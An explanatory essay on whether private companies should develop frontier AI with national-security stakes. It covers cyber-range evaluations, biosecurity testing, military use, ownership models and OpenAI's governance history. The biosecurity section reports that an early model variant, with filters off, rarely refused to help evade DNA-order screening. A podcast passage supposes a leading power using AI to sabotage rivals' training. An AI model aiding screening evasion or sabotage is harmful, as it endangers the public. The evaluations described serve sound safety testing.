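# Whether private firms should develop advanced AI that has national-security stakes

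## Who builds advanced AI, and why governments treat it as a security matter

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of training them. These models write text and code, analyse documents and images, and can carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. At the end of 2026, private companies build almost all of them, and the strongest come from the United States. Governments buy, test and occasionally restrict these models because officials now think national security depends partly on them. The technology has military uses, and the companies that develop it sell the same product to offices and households. People disagree about whether private companies should continue to develop it.

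The disagreement is sharper because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind openly aim to build systems that exceed human performance at most cognitive tasks, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) notes. The paper is a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects catastrophe on the present course. Many people call the companies' goal artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, though companies define it differently.

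### What training a frontier model takes

A frontier model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called model weights. These start out random. During training, a program has the model predict the next word in a passage of text, compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights encode the ability to use language and a great deal of knowledge. Developers then give the model tasks whose results they can grade, such as programming problems, and adjust the weights again to favour the methods that succeeded.

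Frontier training requires many thousands of advanced chips, according to Barnett and Scher. The chips must exchange results constantly, so developers pack them into data centres with their own power supply and cooling. Few companies can design the chips or run data centres of this size, and a developer that owns neither has to rent from those that do. Barnett and Scher think outsiders can probably see much of what an AI project is doing as long as training needs so many chips, but they warn that this could change.

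Skilled researchers are harder to secure with money than chips are. Few people know how to plan a training run and rescue one that goes wrong, and those who do can easily change employers. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in the Cairo Review, observes that even the Chinese government, which has far more power over its companies than Washington has, must worry about losing them, because a laboratory whose best researchers left after a state takeover could fall behind despite privileged access to state computing power.

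Training is slow and expensive, but its product is a computer file containing the model's weights. Anyone who copies that file has the model without paying for the chips, the data centre or the researchers. Most leading developers therefore keep their weights closed and run their models on machines they control, to which customers send requests over the internet. The company can refuse a request, watch for abuse or cut a customer off. Other developers publish their weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and keep it for good, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Theft would have much the same effect, except that only the thief would gain. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its new precautions included stricter isolation and the encryption of checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved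 during training, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### The leading companies at the end of 2026

Three American companies lead in advanced AI: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; and Google, which makes Gemini. All three released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November, all of them closed (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on every company's models and combines the results in an Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index with 65 points (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon follows with 60 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The order depends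 on the test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance, but judged it poor at software engineering (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models in the United States.

The main Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and Zhipu (which makes GLM). Several of them publish weights, although Alibaba kept its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 46 points on its index and the best closed model 58. Moonshot had promised to release Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights but had not yet done so. Artificial Analysis put the gap between open and closed models at 12 points, up from 3. Some of that increase may come from changes to the index, because Artificial Analysis had just replaced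 several of its tests and now relies more on questions or answers that developers cannot see in advance.

### Cyber attack and defence

Of the four kinds of security stakes, those involving computer networks are the best measured. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and directs AI models to attack them without human help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. But the network had no active defenders, and models faced no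 penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target.

AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing. This result came eight months after the one on The Last Ones.

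Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that helped the models. AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, so the public versions would behave differently. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion. A standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a router fault let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network also lacked the cloud services, real users and ageing equipment of an ordinary organisation. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But judging by the defences his agency usually sees, he thought some British companies were "perhaps likely" to be already vulnerable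 to a break-in by one of the latest models working alone.

OpenAI had separately reached a similar judgement about GPT-6 Astra. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy by which the company grades dangerous capabilities, has a top level called "Critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) assigns Astra that grade for cybersecurity, making it the first model to receive it. The grade means that Astra, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A company's grade for its own product under its own rules is weaker evidence than an outside test, though AISI said that Zero Energy supported the grade. The grade also does not mean that Astra can defeat every defence. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that when the security firm Irregular tested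 the later GPT-6.2 Astra, the model exploited unknown flaws in widely used software, but the 15 hardest challenges stayed unsolved and no model beat a fully protected target.

Defenders can also use the same skill to find flaws and fix them before attackers discover them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which the company offers only to approved security customers, found 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, PYMNTS reports. The advantage may not last long, because no company could decide who has these abilities once open models offer them. Citing AISI, Haigh puts open-weight models four to six months behind the frontier and expects abilities comparable to Astra's to appear in open models during 2027.

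### Biological and chemical weapons

A model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon by supplying knowledge that otherwise takes years of training, or by explaining why a laboratory procedure failed. OpenAI grades GPT-6.2 Astra "High" in this field, one level below "Critical". An outside evaluation, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), found that the model remained highly capable on biology tests but showed no clear jump from earlier models.

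SecureBio's results on safeguards were more telling. Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences, and SecureBio tests whether a model will help a customer evade that screening. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused when OpenAI's separate filtering software was off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every such request. Every variant with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. The public's protection therefore depended partly on software around the model, which someone who stole the weights could leave out. It is harder to judge how much a model would help a novice build a weapon, because these tests assess only on-screen answers and building a weapon takes skilled work with physical materials.

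### Military and intelligence use

Armed forces and intelligence agencies want frontier models for some of the same tasks as businesses, such as summarising documents and writing code, and for tasks that no business has. Anthropic had already brought Claude into classified government settings before it quarrelled with the Pentagon in early 2026 over the limits it set on military use. In June, reports suggested that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The Cairo Review presumes that the purpose was future offensive operations, but the reports did not establish this.

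Governments' dependence on AI companies matters as much as what the models can do. An army that uses a company's model to plan logistics or select targets has a problem if the company withdraws the model, changes it or objects to the purpose. The Cairo Review predicts that governments in that position will demand assured access and the right to override the supplier. An ammunition supplier can also refuse to sell, but it can't alter shells it has already delivered, whereas a company that runs a model on its own machines can change the model from one day to the next.

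### The advantage of the country that leads

The remaining stake is the balance of power between states. Barnett and Scher argue that AI progress could upset it, for instance by giving one country a decisive military advantage, and that rivals might go as far as sabotage to prevent this. If models take over a growing share of the research on their successors, whoever has the best model may also improve fastest and so extend their lead, though nobody yet knows how strong this effect will be. OpenAI grades GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement, meaning the ability to help improve AI systems, and it is the first model with that grade that the company has released to the public.

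Not everyone accepts that a national lead makes the world safer. The Cairo Review objects that Anthropic merges the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety rules with the claim that the United States should keep a decisive advantage over China. The more convincingly American companies describe their models as potential weapons, the more reason Beijing has to regard those companies as part of a military project, which gives both governments reason to pull their developers closer. The objection is strong against a policy of denial and secrecy, but it does less to answer the worry that a rival would press on regardless, which is why many American officials want the lead.

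### Public goods and externalities

Economists have two terms for why a market might handle such stakes badly. One is a public good, which nobody can be kept from enjoying and which one person's use does not diminish. National defence is the standard example. An air defence system over a city protects residents whether or not they paid for it, and a new arrival does not weaken anyone else's protection. A private seller could not charge for it household by household, so governments provide it and pay for it with taxes.

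An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. If a maker of fighter aircraft guards its blueprints carelessly to save money, the whole country bears the risk that an enemy steals the design. An AI developer has the same incentive to spend too little on protecting its model's weights. A theft would hurt the company, but most of the damage would fall on hospitals, banks and governments that never dealt with it. Benefits can also reach outsiders. When Firefox's developers repair a flaw, every user of the browser is safer, no matter who paid to find it.

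Access to a closed model is an ordinary private good, since the company can turn away anyone who does not pay. Safety from attacks that use such models is much closer to a public good like defence. But a government can pay for a public good without producing it. The United States, for example, funds its defence through taxes and buys most of its weapons from private companies. If security is a public good, that is a reason for government involvement, but not by itself a reason for government ownership.

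### Ownership, development and use

Much of the argument about "nationalizing" AI, which strictly means transferring a company's ownership to the state, runs three questions together.

An AI developer's owners appoint its directors, take its profits and decide whatever contracts and the law leave open. Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026 and at the same time sold another block to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026). OpenAI was still privately held that month, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI*.

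In the United States, companies largely decide whether to train a model, what safeguards to put on it, when to release it and whether to make its weights open or closed. OpenAI chose to restrict Astra's strongest cyber functions (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, only to organisations it has verified. The government's role is growing, however. A 2026 executive order created a voluntary 30-day procedure through which developers can give officials access to models before release. In a separate episode, government action led to restrictions on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 for a time.

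A developer can control how customers use its model by forbidding certain uses in its contracts and training the model to refuse them, and a legislature can ban those uses outright. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about such limits on use. The company ruled out mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and contesting those limits did not require owning Anthropic.

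State ownership and state control do not always go together. China leaves many of its developers in private hands but steers them through model registration, procurement and the allocation of computing power. The US government has taken a stake in the chip manufacturer Intel, but such a stake need not give it a say over individual products. The Cairo Review concludes that authority over release now matters more than ownership. That holds only if a government can obtain through contracts and law what an owner could simply decide, and whether it can is disputed.

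### Four positions

Supporters of open competition would leave frontier AI to rival companies under general law, because they expect competition to speed up progress and keep any one developer from becoming too powerful. Others trust private development only by mission-bound companies, whose charter, ownership or published promises commit them to put a public purpose above profit. Under public direction, companies would stay private, but the government would have a binding or negotiated say over what they develop, what they release and how customers use it. Advocates of a state project want the government to fund and command the work, because they believe no private body should hold a technology that a nation's security depends on.

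## The case for leaving development to competing companies

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market think tank R Street, argued for open competition in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* in June 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed that the public own half of the largest AI companies, and Trump administration officials were discussing smaller stakes with the companies. Thierer opposed both ideas, which he thinks share the mistaken premise that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets.

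The economist Tyler Cowen had taken a similar view in a March column for The Free Press. In its closing lines, which he quoted on his blog in *The AI arms race* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), he called for "tech accelerationism mixed with capitalism", prudent military procurement and some of the old anti-war movement's suspicion of the American state.

Thierer, Huddleston and DeHaven all want AI to be subject to law. Thierer accepts broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry. In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) support enforcing existing law against fraud, civil rights abuses and other specific harms, and restricting the government's own use of data and AI. They object to officials deciding which companies and methods succeed.

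### Many attempts or one plan

Thierer describes markets as "a discovery process". Nobody knows in advance which training method or product will work, so several companies risk their own money on different answers. Customers and investors abandon the failures, and rivals copy what succeeds. Thierer expects that if the state owned the developers, officials would choose the firms, the technical approaches and the acceptable uses, and bureaucracies tend to preserve what they have chosen. Huddleston and DeHaven recall a 1998 headline calling Yahoo the winner of the search wars and a 2007 headline about whether MySpace would ever lose its monopoly. Both companies later lost to competitors, so a government that had invested in either as its national champion would have chosen the wrong company.

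The short history of frontier AI fits this argument well. An official choosing a national champion in 2014 would probably have picked Google. OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, now both rank above Google on Artificial Analysis's index.

It is less clear how different the companies' attempts are. In February, Cowen appeared on *AI With a Western Soul* (Sullivan and Finer, 2026), a podcast by President Biden's former national security adviser and his deputy. He said that none of the leading American models was much better than the others, because the technology spreads so quickly. Fast copying is one of the benefits competition is supposed to bring. But it also suggests that the companies explore a narrower range of ideas than one would expect from their number, since they all train very large models on similar hardware.

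A state programme can also pursue several approaches at once. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, developed several ways of enriching uranium side by side because its leaders did not know which would work. Airbus began as a joint venture backed by European governments and broke into a market that American manufacturers dominated. R Street's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* concedes that success but calls the overall record mixed. When production of the A380 airliner fell two years behind schedule in 2006, French and German leaders bargained over whose workers would lose their jobs, and the company's chief executive called such interference "a poison". Thierer's argument is therefore stronger against a single state laboratory than against a government that pays rival teams.

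### How competitive the industry is

A market also needs enough independent competitors, and critics doubt that frontier AI has them. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a position paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, warns that an AI oligopoly would shut out start-ups, become less innovative and overcharge taxpayers. It suggests separating chip makers, cloud providers and model developers, much as earlier reformers wanted to stop railways from favouring their own coal companies.

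Glenn Lockwood, who has worked in government supercomputing, published a hostile commentary on the paper. He asks why people in the AI business work more than 60 hours a week if they face little competition, and how anyone can predict a monopoly in an industry with no clear path to profit. He also doubts that combining the layers in one company brings much advantage. He cites Intel as a warning because it designs and manufactures chips but has done worse than Nvidia, which only designs them.

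Rivalry between models is intense, as the three flagship releases within ten days in November showed, but their developers depend on a few suppliers. Lockwood himself points out that chip designers all rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Developers without their own data centres rent from a few cloud companies, and Google owns part of Anthropic, its competitor. Thierer's picture of thousands of entrepreneurs fits the businesses that build products on frontier models much better than it fits the companies that train them.

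Even a few competing companies make more attempts at developing advanced AI than a single ministry would. But if the benefit comes from their independence, the government has to protect that independence by enforcing antitrust law.

### Private and public money

Companies have raised money for AI on a scale that no public research programme approaches. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the October capital-spending guidance from the four American companies that build the most data centres. The table compares these figures with two approximate public ones.

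| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Amazon, 2026 | $220 billion |
| Google (Alphabet), 2026 | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft, 2026 | $170 billion |
| Meta, 2026 | $135–145 billion |
| The four companies together, 2026 | $720–740 billion |
| US federal research and development, all fields, one year | about $200 billion |
| Manhattan Project to the end of 1945, in today's prices | about $35 billion |

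The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $36 billion in today's prices. The four companies will spend around twenty times that in a single year. In the third quarter alone they spent over $210 billion, about as much as the federal government spends on all research in a year.

These sums measure different things. Capital spending pays for buildings and equipment, including Amazon's warehouses and computers that run ordinary business software, whereas research budgets also pay for salaries and experiments. The comparison also does not mean that the government could not afford a frontier programme, since the United States spends close to a trillion dollars a year on defence. But companies can move faster. A board can approve a data centre in weeks, while a public programme needs Congress to approve funding and keep renewing it.

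Private investors can also withdraw their money quickly. According to Financial Times figures cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, the combined free cash flow (cash left after capital spending) of Google, Meta and Amazon fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later. Four technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their quarterly results, and Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are now planning large sales of securities to help pay for their expansion.

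Companies can outspend government agencies only while investors expect a return. Schneier and Sanders's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) starts from this weakness. Supporters of competition would let the investors take the loss. *Is State Capitalism Coming to AI?* (2026), a post on the trade-law site IELP Blog, considers a public purchase of unprofitable AI companies the weakest case for state ownership, because taxpayers would be covering losses that private investors had chosen to risk.

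### Pay, staff and the government's record with software

According to the summary in TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), the main argument in Cowen's column is about talent. Top researchers command tens of millions of dollars, and governments have a poor record of scaling up advanced software. The ordinary federal salary scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, so an agency that followed it could not come close to the best offers.

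Other witnesses agree about the talent gap, including some who want much more regulation. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canada's parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that companies have far more talent because investors' money lets them pay far more, and that correcting the imbalance would take a long time. The US government may be losing talent. Finer said on the podcast that about 10,000 people with doctorates in science and technical fields left the federal government in the first year of Trump's second term. That figure is a host's recollection, not an official count, but Cowen agreed that the government had lost a lot of talent and called its treatment of science a big setback.

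The government's record on software is harder to interpret. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The government has no business in AI* cites the tax agency's obsolete programming language and the failed launch of Healthcare.gov, the federal health insurance website, and predicts that a government AI "would be obsolete before it was finished". Lockwood also opposes a public AI programme, but he considers Healthcare.gov a useless comparison because running a generic web service takes different skills from leading AI research. He thinks a better comparison is national supercomputing, where the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation have succeeded for decades by relying heavily on contractors.

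His example partly supports the companies' case, because contractors did much of the work. But it also means a government can run an advanced computing programme without putting every researcher on its own pay scale. Some tasks, such as the testing that Britain's AISI does, also need far fewer people. Schneier and Sanders also point to public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore. These are evidence that public bodies can train useful models, but not that they can lead, since none has produced a model that competes with Claude or GPT.

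### The public research behind private models

The Vanderbilt paper draws on the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who argues that federal research and missions produced many of the breakthroughs that private companies later sold. This objection matters for Thierer's argument because he treats the internet as the main proof that free experimentation works. The internet grew out of ARPANET, which the Pentagon's research agency funded. University researchers also worked for decades, with public grants, on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI models, before companies hired the people who understood it.

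Lockwood replies that AI has long benefited from work shared between industry, universities and government. He asks for an argument that the industry would now move faster with more state involvement. Private firms have also contributed research as well as products. Google researchers published the transformer, the design that current language models are built on, in 2017.

Public money seems to have mattered most before there was anything to sell, and private money once scale became the main obstacle. That history weakens any claim that companies owe nothing to the state, and it may justify giving the public a share of the profits, but it does not show that a state laboratory would train a better model today. Supporters of competition also have reason to worry about cuts to public science, because the companies' next method may depend on research that no investor would yet fund.

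### Losing the lead to China

Thierer and Cowen warn that a government takeover would help America's rivals. Thierer thinks that the United States leads because it let entrepreneurs experiment, and that it would lose this advantage by copying the centralised methods of authoritarian governments. In TBPN Digest's summary, Cowen argues that bureaucratic procurement would destroy the companies responsible for American progress, and he notes that private firms build the strongest models even in China.

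China is an awkward example for those who would leave development to competing companies, however, because its private developers have stayed fairly close to the frontier despite heavy state direction. Their record is evidence that private companies can do well without being left alone.

How much the United States could lose depends on the size of its lead. Cowen told Sullivan and Finer that in the most likely scenarios China stays about a year behind. He doubted that the gap would grow, partly because Chinese developers "distill" American models, training their own models on the American models' answers. He supported restrictions on chip exports to China but expected their value to fade. He added that China's larger energy supply might make up for weaker models.

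Cowen also doubted the value of a lead. He said even a decisive one would give Washington only "a temporary window" of two or three years, like the one it had before the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb. Sullivan, who shared his doubts, raised the opposing argument that the leader could use AI to sabotage its rivals' training and keep them behind. Cowen answered that China could disconnect the systems that mattered.

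This leaves the argument with a problem. If a one-year lead brings little lasting advantage, avoiding an oversight procedure that takes a few weeks gains little. If the lead could decide the balance of power, speed matters a great deal, but so does the question of why a private board should control something so valuable. Cowen answers that question in the lines he quoted from his column, where he says the biggest risk comes from the government that holds the most powerful AI, not from the companies. His argument is about the concentration of power, and it would hold even if China were far behind.

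Two interruptions in 2026 give a little evidence about the effects of delay. In June, the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its most advanced models, and the company suspended access to the models for less than three weeks. OpenAI postponed the wide release of GPT-5.6 that same month at the administration's request, CTV News reported. American models still led the rankings in November, so these short release delays did not end the country's lead. But a government takeover that drove researchers away or held up training for a year could do far more damage.

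Companies also benefit from the fear of China. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has presented the future as a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian version, which makes restraint at home look like help for an adversary. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, criticises the arms-race metaphor for reducing a broad economic technology to a contest that only one country can win. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson takes the contest more seriously but describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers, slowed only by money and physics.

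The argument could be true even though the companies benefit from it. But their interest is a reason to ask anyone who invokes China how long a particular rule would delay development, and to compare that delay with the size of the gap with China.

### A government that regulates what it owns

A state that owned a developer would also set its safety rules and buy its products. Huddleston and DeHaven warn that a regulator might hesitate to enforce a rule that lowered the value of the public's shares, a purchasing office might favor the government's own company, and a president might push the company to serve political ends while claiming to protect the taxpayers' investment. Even a small stake could create a conflict of interest. When OpenAI offered one in the summer, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) observed that the government would acquire a vested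 interest in whether to limit a model's release.

Governments have used shareholdings to overrule companies. In 2015 the French state spent about $1.3 billion to temporarily raise its stake in the carmaker Renault and defeat a voting rule the board supported. The Trump administration used its special rights in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing a plant in Illinois. But a state shareholding does not always hurt a business. Mike Dolan notes in *Automatic for the people?* that Intel's value rose about fivefold after Washington took a tenth of the company, although a boom in demand for chips could explain much of that.

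Some critics of public ownership say it would give the government too much control over AI companies, and others say it would make the government too timid to regulate them. People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank that supports public ownership, finds these objections inconsistent, but both problems could occur in the same company. Officials might interfere with what a model tells its users and still go easy on a safety rule that would cost the treasury money. S. Yash Kalash offers a more practical reply to the critics in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposing that any public shares go into a separate fund with limited votes, kept apart from the regulators.

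The conflict also exists under private ownership. The Pentagon was Anthropic's customer when the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that bars a supplier's products from covered government work. Huddleston and DeHaven object that the government could have cancelled the contract and found another vendor. The government used its regulatory power in a dispute over a purchase, even though it owned no part of Anthropic. Government ownership would add a financial motive to this conflict.

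### Thierer's lessons from communications

Thierer supports his warnings with the history of American communications. For much of the past century, he writes, officials controlled the airwaves, licensed broadcasters, set prices and limited who could enter the market. They protected regional and national monopolies, and consumers lost choices as the markets stagnated.

The history of the telephone network supports Thierer on consumer choice. AT&T held a regulated near-monopoly for decades and largely prevented customers from attaching other companies' equipment to its lines. After the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) opened the network to such devices in 1968, rival manufacturers brought out telephones, answering machines and modems. But research did not stagnate in the same way. AT&T's Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947, during the monopoly. Even AEI's *On AI’s 70th Birthday,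 a Warning About Excessive Regulation*, which shares Thierer's suspicion of regulators, accepts that Bell Labs kept producing groundbreaking work after the government's antitrust action against AT&T.

Government control of the airwaves also had mixed results, which depended more on the rules for using them than on who controlled them. Licensing restricted the number of broadcasters, and Thierer points out that the FCC's current chairman has threatened licences over news coverage he disliked. But mobile phones and Wi-Fi spread while the government still controlled the spectrum, because it began auctioning licences in 1994 and left some frequencies open to anyone.

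Competition also needed official help to get started. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone markets to new companies, and Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* counts over 100 rulemakings and other actions that the FCC took to carry it out. The paper uses the Act to argue for an expert regulator. Thierer calls the law essential in the title of his chapter in *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (Jamison, Hundt and Thierer, 2026), but he also calls it a failure.

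R Street's essay on golden shares, which are small stakes with special powers, blames Germany's slow broadband on the state's remaining shareholding in Deutsche Telekom and contrasts Germany with Scandinavia. But Norway's government owns more than half of Telenor, and Sweden's is the largest shareholder in Telia, so state shareholdings cannot by themselves explain why Germany fell behind.

AT&T was also private throughout, apart from about a year of federal control that began in 1918. Most of Thierer's American examples concern private monopolies that regulators protected. So does the remark he quotes from the economist Alfred Kahn, that regulators tend to confuse the public interest with the interests of existing companies. Kahn later ran the agency that controlled airline routes and fares, and helped to abolish it. This history is therefore a stronger warning against close public direction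 of a few favoured AI companies than against state ownership.

### Whether foreign customers would trust state-owned AI

American developers sell to the whole world, which Cowen thinks has political as well as commercial benefits. He told Sullivan and Finer that the spread of models trained mostly on Western writing may be the greatest soft-power victory in history. Supporters of competition fear that state ownership would endanger this influence.

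IELP Blog gives two reasons why foreign customers might leave. If the American government paid its citizens a dividend from AI profits, foreign customers would be financing a benefit they could not receive. They would also worry more about American officials getting their data. The post predicts that foreign governments would respond by building up their own AI industries. Quartz calls this "the Huawei problem in reverse". Washington has long questioned whether Huawei, a Chinese equipment maker, is independent of Beijing.

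But foreign distrust has already grown without state ownership. Cameron Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how American intelligence collected data through private internet companies. He writes in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) that customers in Europe began looking for alternatives, even though the first reports exaggerated the agencies' access. Europe's highest court has since struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States.

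The June order against Anthropic provoked a similar reaction. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying too heavily on particular models. The European commissioner responsible for technological sovereignty described the cutoff as another wake-up call. Kerry counts about 46 countries putting public money into some 135 AI projects of their own. Many of those projects must have begun before June, so the count reflects a general wish for independence rather than the effect of the order.

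A state shareholding would probably deepen this distrust. But a foreign hospital or ministry that depends on an American model has to worry that Washington could read its data or cut off its access, and Washington has shown that it can make a company cut off access without owning any of its shares. Private ownership reassures such a customer only if the law also limits what officials may order the company to do. Kerry therefore wants Congress to replace sudden orders with published rules, and the administration to include allies in the safety reviews of leading models.

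## The case for companies bound by a founding mission, and how those commitments have held

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic thought the motives of a developer's owners mattered. They believed that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm and that nobody could prevent its development, so they wanted careful people to develop it first. Supporters of open competition care little about owners' motives because they expect rivals and customers to discipline them.

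In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk that later became evidence in their lawsuit, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. Anthropic reasons the same way in the constitution it published in January 2026 to describe the character it wants Claude to have. The company calls its work "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave the frontier to others.

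People with these fears could have advised governments or published safety research without training large models. OpenAI rejected that course in its 2018 Charter, arguing that advocacy alone would not be enough and that it had to be at the leading edge to influence AI's effect on society. In a 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI added the technical reason that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

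The founders also expected money and rivalry to tempt them, so they gave up some of their freedom in advance. The same essay explains that OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was meant to weaken one such temptation, since the prospect of unlimited profits might lead a company to risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous.

A company bound by a founding mission appeals to a government worried about national security because, unlike an ordinary competitor, it has a reason to give up a profitable release when no law requires it to. But the mission doesn't give the government control over the company. The founders named humanity as the beneficiary, voters didn't choose the people who interpret the mission, and those people may refuse a government's requests, as Anthropic did over military uses of Claude.

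A further objection is that every careful newcomer adds another competitor. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they feared it was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Musk then started xAI, and OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, started Safe Superintelligence. Each company founded on the belief that AI is coming anyway makes that belief more accurate. Defenders can answer that Google and Meta had the money and the researchers to proceed without any of these companies. Advanced AI probably would have arrived anyway, but it is less certain that it would have arrived as quickly. Either way, the argument depends on whether the founders keep their promises when doing so would hurt their companies.

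### OpenAI's promises from 2015 to 2019

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its backers pledged $1 billion, but the non-profit eventually received only about $130 million in donations. An early OpenAI web page, *Mission*, described a staff of 60 who would work towards safe AGI regardless of opportunities for selfish gain.

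OpenAI's most unusual promise, made in its Charter, was to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The company gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger and left the details to case-by-case agreements. The clause addresses a real danger, because two developers close to AGI may both cut back on testing. But no rival had an enforceable contract, and OpenAI's own directors would have judged whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to qualify.

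Donations could not pay for large training runs, so in 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investment, placed it under the non-profit's control and capped the returns. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. At 100 times, its return would be capped at $100 billion, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in the world. The founders included a cap because they thought OpenAI could become that valuable, as it later did.

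The non-profit's directors had a duty to the mission, not to investors, and could dismiss the chief executive. On paper, this was the strongest safeguard at any leading developer.

### The board crisis of November 2023

The directors used that power on 17 November 2023, when four of the six, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave few details. One of the four, Helen Toner, said months later that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures.

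The company's staff and its largest investor then sided with Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Sutskever, who had changed his mind. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. When executives warned that the company might collapse, Toner replied, according to the New York Times, that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. Altman returned within five days. Toner, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley, who had all voted against him, left the board.

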